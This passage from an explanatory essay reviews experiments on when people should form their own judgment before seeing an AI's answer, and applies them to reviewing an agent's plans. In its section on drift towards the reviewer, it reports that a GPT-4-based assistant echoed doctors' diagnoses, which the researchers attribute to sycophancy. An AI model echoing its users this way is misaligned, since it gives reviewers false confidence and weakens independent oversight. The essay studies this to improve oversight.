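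*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies the same idea to social science research done with AI. People approve the choices at certain stages of an analysis before they can see the results that depend on those choices, so they can't pick a method because it gives the answer they want.

### Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first or second

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. The doctors completed 254 written cases based on real patients. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then a final diagnosis and three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers out of 19 without knowing which group they came from.

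The AI was a customised version of GPT-4. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group gave it the case and could use its analysis from the start. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google and medical databases, and then gave the AI the case and their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise both the doctor's answers and its own. The doctors could then revise their answers.

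| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to its median score.)

Doctors did better with the AI whether they used it first or second. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, a difference that could easily be chance (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

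This is evidence against making doctors answer first, though it isn't strong. The final diagnosis and next steps were worth only 4 of the 19 marks, so the 8.9-point difference is about a third of a mark per case. The comparison was also one of several secondary ones, which makes a chance result more likely.

The 75% is the average score for the AI-second group's first answers, not a separate group's, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any corrections the doctors would have made on a second look without the AI. Still, the doctors were willing to change their minds, and their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

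An earlier trial used the same cases but gave doctors ordinary GPT-4, and they did not do significantly better than doctors without it. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference in results to their customised version, which was designed to compare the doctor's opinion with the AI's. That is plausible, but the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI. In that trial, 8% had never used a generative AI system, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

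### An AI that drifts towards the reviewer

The AI had been told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers noticed in the transcripts that its "independent" analysis often resembled what the doctor had just written. To check, they took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that a doctor had first written down without AI help.

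When the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%), compared with 1 of 29 (3%) when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, and the researchers thought of the check only after noticing the pattern, but the difference in diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance.

This drift defeats much of the purpose of a second opinion. The researchers had the AI list five diagnoses to broaden the doctor's thinking. If three of the five come from the doctor, only two can be new. The doctor may also gain confidence from the agreement without realising that the AI has largely repeated their own answer. The drift might explain part of the AI-first group's advantage, since only that group reliably got an independent analysis, but the trial didn't test this.

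Everett and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can develop when developers train models on human ratings. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) offers a more general explanation. A language model generates each word from the text before it, so anything already in the conversation can affect the answer. The paper presents a proof that an irrelevant number earlier in the conversation always affects the answer at least slightly. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions, and the effect could be tiny, as it was when Jhang showed newer models clearly random numbers. Even so, leaving the doctor's diagnosis out of the conversation is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

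The reviewer and the agent therefore both have to plan without seeing the other's plan. The agent should start in a new session with only the original brief, and save its plan before it or another model compares the two plans. Some of the doctors who broke the trial's rules accidentally came close to this by pasting in the case without their answers. An agent that can search the reviewer's files needs more care, since it might find the reviewer's plan there.

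Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both missed. Suppose the reviewer lists six risks in the database move and the agent lists ten, with four on both lists. Together they have found 12. The agent found four of the reviewer's six, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the risks, there are 15, so about three are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way, by counting how many animals they catch twice.

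If the agent had seen the reviewer's list and included all six risks among its ten, the same calculation would give a total of ten, implying that no risks had been missed. The estimate tends to be too low even when the lists are made independently, because some risks are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to spot.

### When deciding first improves decisions

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer tends to make people stick to their own. This helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the overall effect depends on who is wrong more often.

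Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and an AI 90%, roughly as in the doctors' trial, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 225, and the reviewer is right and the AI wrong in 75. If deciding first makes the reviewer keep their own answer in an extra 20% of each kind of case, the reviewer gains 15 right answers and loses 45. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the reviewer would gain 60 and lose 30.

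In general, if deciding first makes people keep their own answer in an extra share s of both kinds of case, the change in their accuracy is

s × (reviewer's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

This kind of stubbornness helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. A strong AI makes few errors for an independent reviewer to catch. If reviewers adopt most of its correct answers whether they make their own plan before or after seeing the AI's, their results will be similar, as the doctors' were.

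The same person may be more accurate than the AI about one part of a plan and less accurate about another. The television owner from earlier sections knows better than any agent whether they prefer a cheap repair or a nearby one, so they have good reason to write that preference down before seeing the AI's plan. But they may know nothing about how long the repair takes, in which case guessing beforehand could only make it harder to judge the AI's estimate.

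Deciding first would work better than the formula suggests if it made people resist wrong advice more than right advice. Two older experiments give some idea of whether it does.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. A finding rated 59% is hardly different from one rated 60%, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' diagnoses at that point suggests the triangle influenced them.

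Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. When a finding could be life-threatening, the two groups agreed with the AI's triangles about equally often, perhaps because everyone looked more carefully.

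Answering before seeing the AI's answer reduced agreement with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least, so the correct answers should be the most reliable.

| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

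Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 90% for those who answered first, while the AI alone scored 94%. With only 19 radiologists, these small differences are uncertain, but they fit the formula, since the AI was somewhat more accurate than the people using it.

In the other experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions, but got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of cases. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

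When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its choice immediately and 48% of the time with the three designs combined. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the result doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

| Picked the right ingredient | All cases | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
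| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Designs meant to make people think | 57% | 27% |

The designs made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but barely changed their overall accuracy, so they must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). This result is better than the formula would predict for an AI that was right far more often than unaided people, so the designs probably made people a little more discerning. But people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes with these designs than with no AI.

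### Recent experiments on when people see the AI's answer

Deciding first can also make people consult an AI more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

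On average, people got 33% of the puzzles right without AI, 49% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start, and 67% when they answered first and could consult it afterwards. The last group's first answers were right 38% of the time. This group then used an average of 1.33 of the prepared questions for ChatGPT, compared with 0.63 in the group that had it from the start.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with the radiologists, who agreed with the AI less after answering first. But the AI's answers to the puzzles were always right, and people had to click to see them. Someone who was sure that the ball cost 10 cents might see no reason to click. Seeing the same puzzle on a second screen may have made people doubt their answer, and it gave them another chance to solve the puzzle themselves. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can't show whether deciding first protects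 people from bad advice.

Writing a reasoned recommendation is closer to making a plan. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

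The essays earned points for valid arguments, for citing documents and for judging how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for mistakes. These are the average scores:

| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. The change in pattern between 10 and 30 minutes was significant (p < 0.001).

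One group had the chatbot only at the beginning and another had it only at the end, and both worked alone for two-thirds of the time. Among people who began alone, those in the longer session wrote about 1.8 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them than those in the shorter session. Among people who began with the chatbot, the difference was only 0.3. They seem to have had trouble thinking of anything beyond its answers, even after 20 minutes without it.

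Late access also made the essays less one-sided. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 instead of 4.4. Eight of the people with late access had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot. They then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour, all of which had appeared in its replies, so it was useful for finding arguments they had missed. But the scores only count arguments, so they don't show whether anyone reached a better decision.

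Order has a similar effect on shoppers. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews either before or after four actual reviews. The summary shifted people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but by 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

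This may be partly sensible, because a summary adds less once someone has read some of the reviews. But people also misjudged how much the summary had affected them. They ranked it more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, although it had moved their opinion more than the reviews had in about 28%. A reviewer who says that an agent's summary made no difference may therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to record an opinion before reading the summary.

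Another way to keep people's judgment independent is to ask them only part of the question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern. A company could similarly ask an engineer how to restore the old database, without showing them the agent's plan for the move.

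### Letting the computer criticise the person's plan

In a critiquing system, the person proposes a solution and the computer looks for faults in it. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments, to criticise the doctor's plan instead. Doctors had complained about having to override its recommendations.

In 1999, Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues, including Philip Smith from the flight-planning research, published a test of a critiquing system for blood banks. Technologists there identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react badly with a transfusion. The technologists worked through each case themselves, while the program checked their work and pointed out likely mistakes, such as ruling out an antibody without good grounds. Misdiagnosis disappeared in three of the four test cases. The program's knowledge didn't fully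 cover the fourth case, and some technologists still got it wrong.

This arrangement has advantages over the flight planner, which showed a finished route at the start of each case. A technologist who has worked through the evidence is better placed to notice that a case is beyond the program's competence. The program can also point out a mistake as soon as the technologist makes it, before they build the rest of their answer on it.

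However, an AI critic that starts from the person's plan may adopt its framing, just as a human reviewer can adopt an agent's. If the television owner writes "find the cheapest shop that can come at six", the AI may check prices and opening hours without asking whether the television is worth repairing. The AI's drift towards the doctors' diagnoses suggests that this is a danger for language models. The blood-bank program was less prone to it because it could check the technologists' work against explicit rules. For most plans, it would be safer for the AI to write its own plan before criticising the person's.

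### Goals and options that people forget

A reviewer's own plan can also leave out things that matter to them. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their goals for an important decision, then showed them a longer list and asked which goals applied. People had left out nearly half of the goals they later recognised as their own. They rated the missing goals almost as important as the ones they had thought of.

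People may tick some goals because they appear on the list, so "nearly half" could be too high. But the finding is still a reason not to treat the reviewer's plan as the standard. If the agent's plan includes a goal that the reviewer's doesn't, such as warning customers, the reviewer may have forgotten something they care about.

In research published in 2015, Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney found that people working alone also missed many good options, but thought of more and better ones when they used their goals as prompts. For example, a database manager might ask what would best protect the records, then what would cause customers the least trouble, instead of trying to think of a complete plan at once. In the flight-planning experiments, pilots who drew their own routes missed good ones too. An AI judge gains little from writing its own answer if it can't solve the problem.

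An AI could help at this stage by asking questions instead of proposing a plan. A question such as "Who will be affected if this goes wrong?" would still direct the reviewer's attention, perhaps to the customers, but it wouldn't suggest what to do about them.

Some evidence suggests that people would like this kind of help. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams preferred an AI that answered when asked over one that offered ideas unprompted, which one participant found "patronising". Fewer than a quarter of the teams' final ideas came from the AI. These findings mostly concern the teams' preferences, so they don't show which version leads to better ideas.

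### Whether reviewers cling to their first view

Reviewers who make their own plan first could become anchored to it instead of to the AI's. Academic peer review raises the same worry, because reviewers score a paper before they read the authors' reply and can then change their score. At one large AI conference in 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied, though that might only mean that most replies were unconvincing.

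In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, a 2024 randomised trial, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper. The paper presented its main result in an animated graph, which showed that its method worked well. The first frame showed almost no improvement, so the result was easy to hide by showing that frame alone.

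One group saw the working animation from the start. The second group saw only the frozen frame, wrote a review and gave scores. The researchers then told the second group that a technical error had stopped the animation, showed them the full version and let them revise their scores. If people anchor on their first judgment, the revised scores should have stayed below those of the first group.

The frozen graph lowered the initial scores. The researchers compared the groups by calculating the chance that a random reviewer who saw the animation from the start gave a higher score than a random reviewer who first saw the frozen graph. Ties counted as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For the score on the paper's evaluation, the part the graph affected, the figure was 0.64 before the correction and 0.49 afterwards. For the overall score, it fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The researchers found no significant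 evidence of anchoring.

With 108 participants, the trial could have missed a small effect. Reviewers could also change their scores unusually easily, because the new evidence was clear and they had no mistake to admit, having judged the graph correctly as they saw it. A reviewer who has to admit that an agent's plan is better than their own may find changing a score harder.

The veterinary radiologists were much more reluctant to change their answers. Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's opinion, including about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Yet the AI was more accurate than they were and, judging by the accuracy figures, was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. Fogliato and colleagues point to research suggesting that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and that those who do tend to feel more regret even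 though reversing improves results. Going back over 33 findings is also tedious, so some radiologists may not have bothered.

The difference may come from what the reviewers saw after giving their first answer. The radiologists, who changed their minds least, got the AI's verdict and its confidence. The doctors got a list of disagreements with comments, and the peer reviewers got new evidence. No experiment here compares these kinds of feedback directly, but the results suggest that an agent should explain each disagreement with a fact that the reviewer can check. For example, telling a reviewer that the old system can't run alongside the new one gives them more reason to change their plan than just recommending the change.

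### The cost in time

The extra time was modest in both medical experiments. Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first. The gap grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. But both groups had to work through each case anyway, and the added time could be much greater for someone who would otherwise only read the agent's plan.

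Whether a reviewer should make their own plan first depends on how much a bad plan would cost. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs $100 and a failed database move would cost $50,000, an hour of planning pays for itself if it lowers the chance of approving a bad plan by more than 0.2 percentage points. An hour of planning is unlikely to pay for itself on a $150 television repair, but the owner can still take ten seconds to write "cheapest shop that can come at six" before opening the agent's plan.
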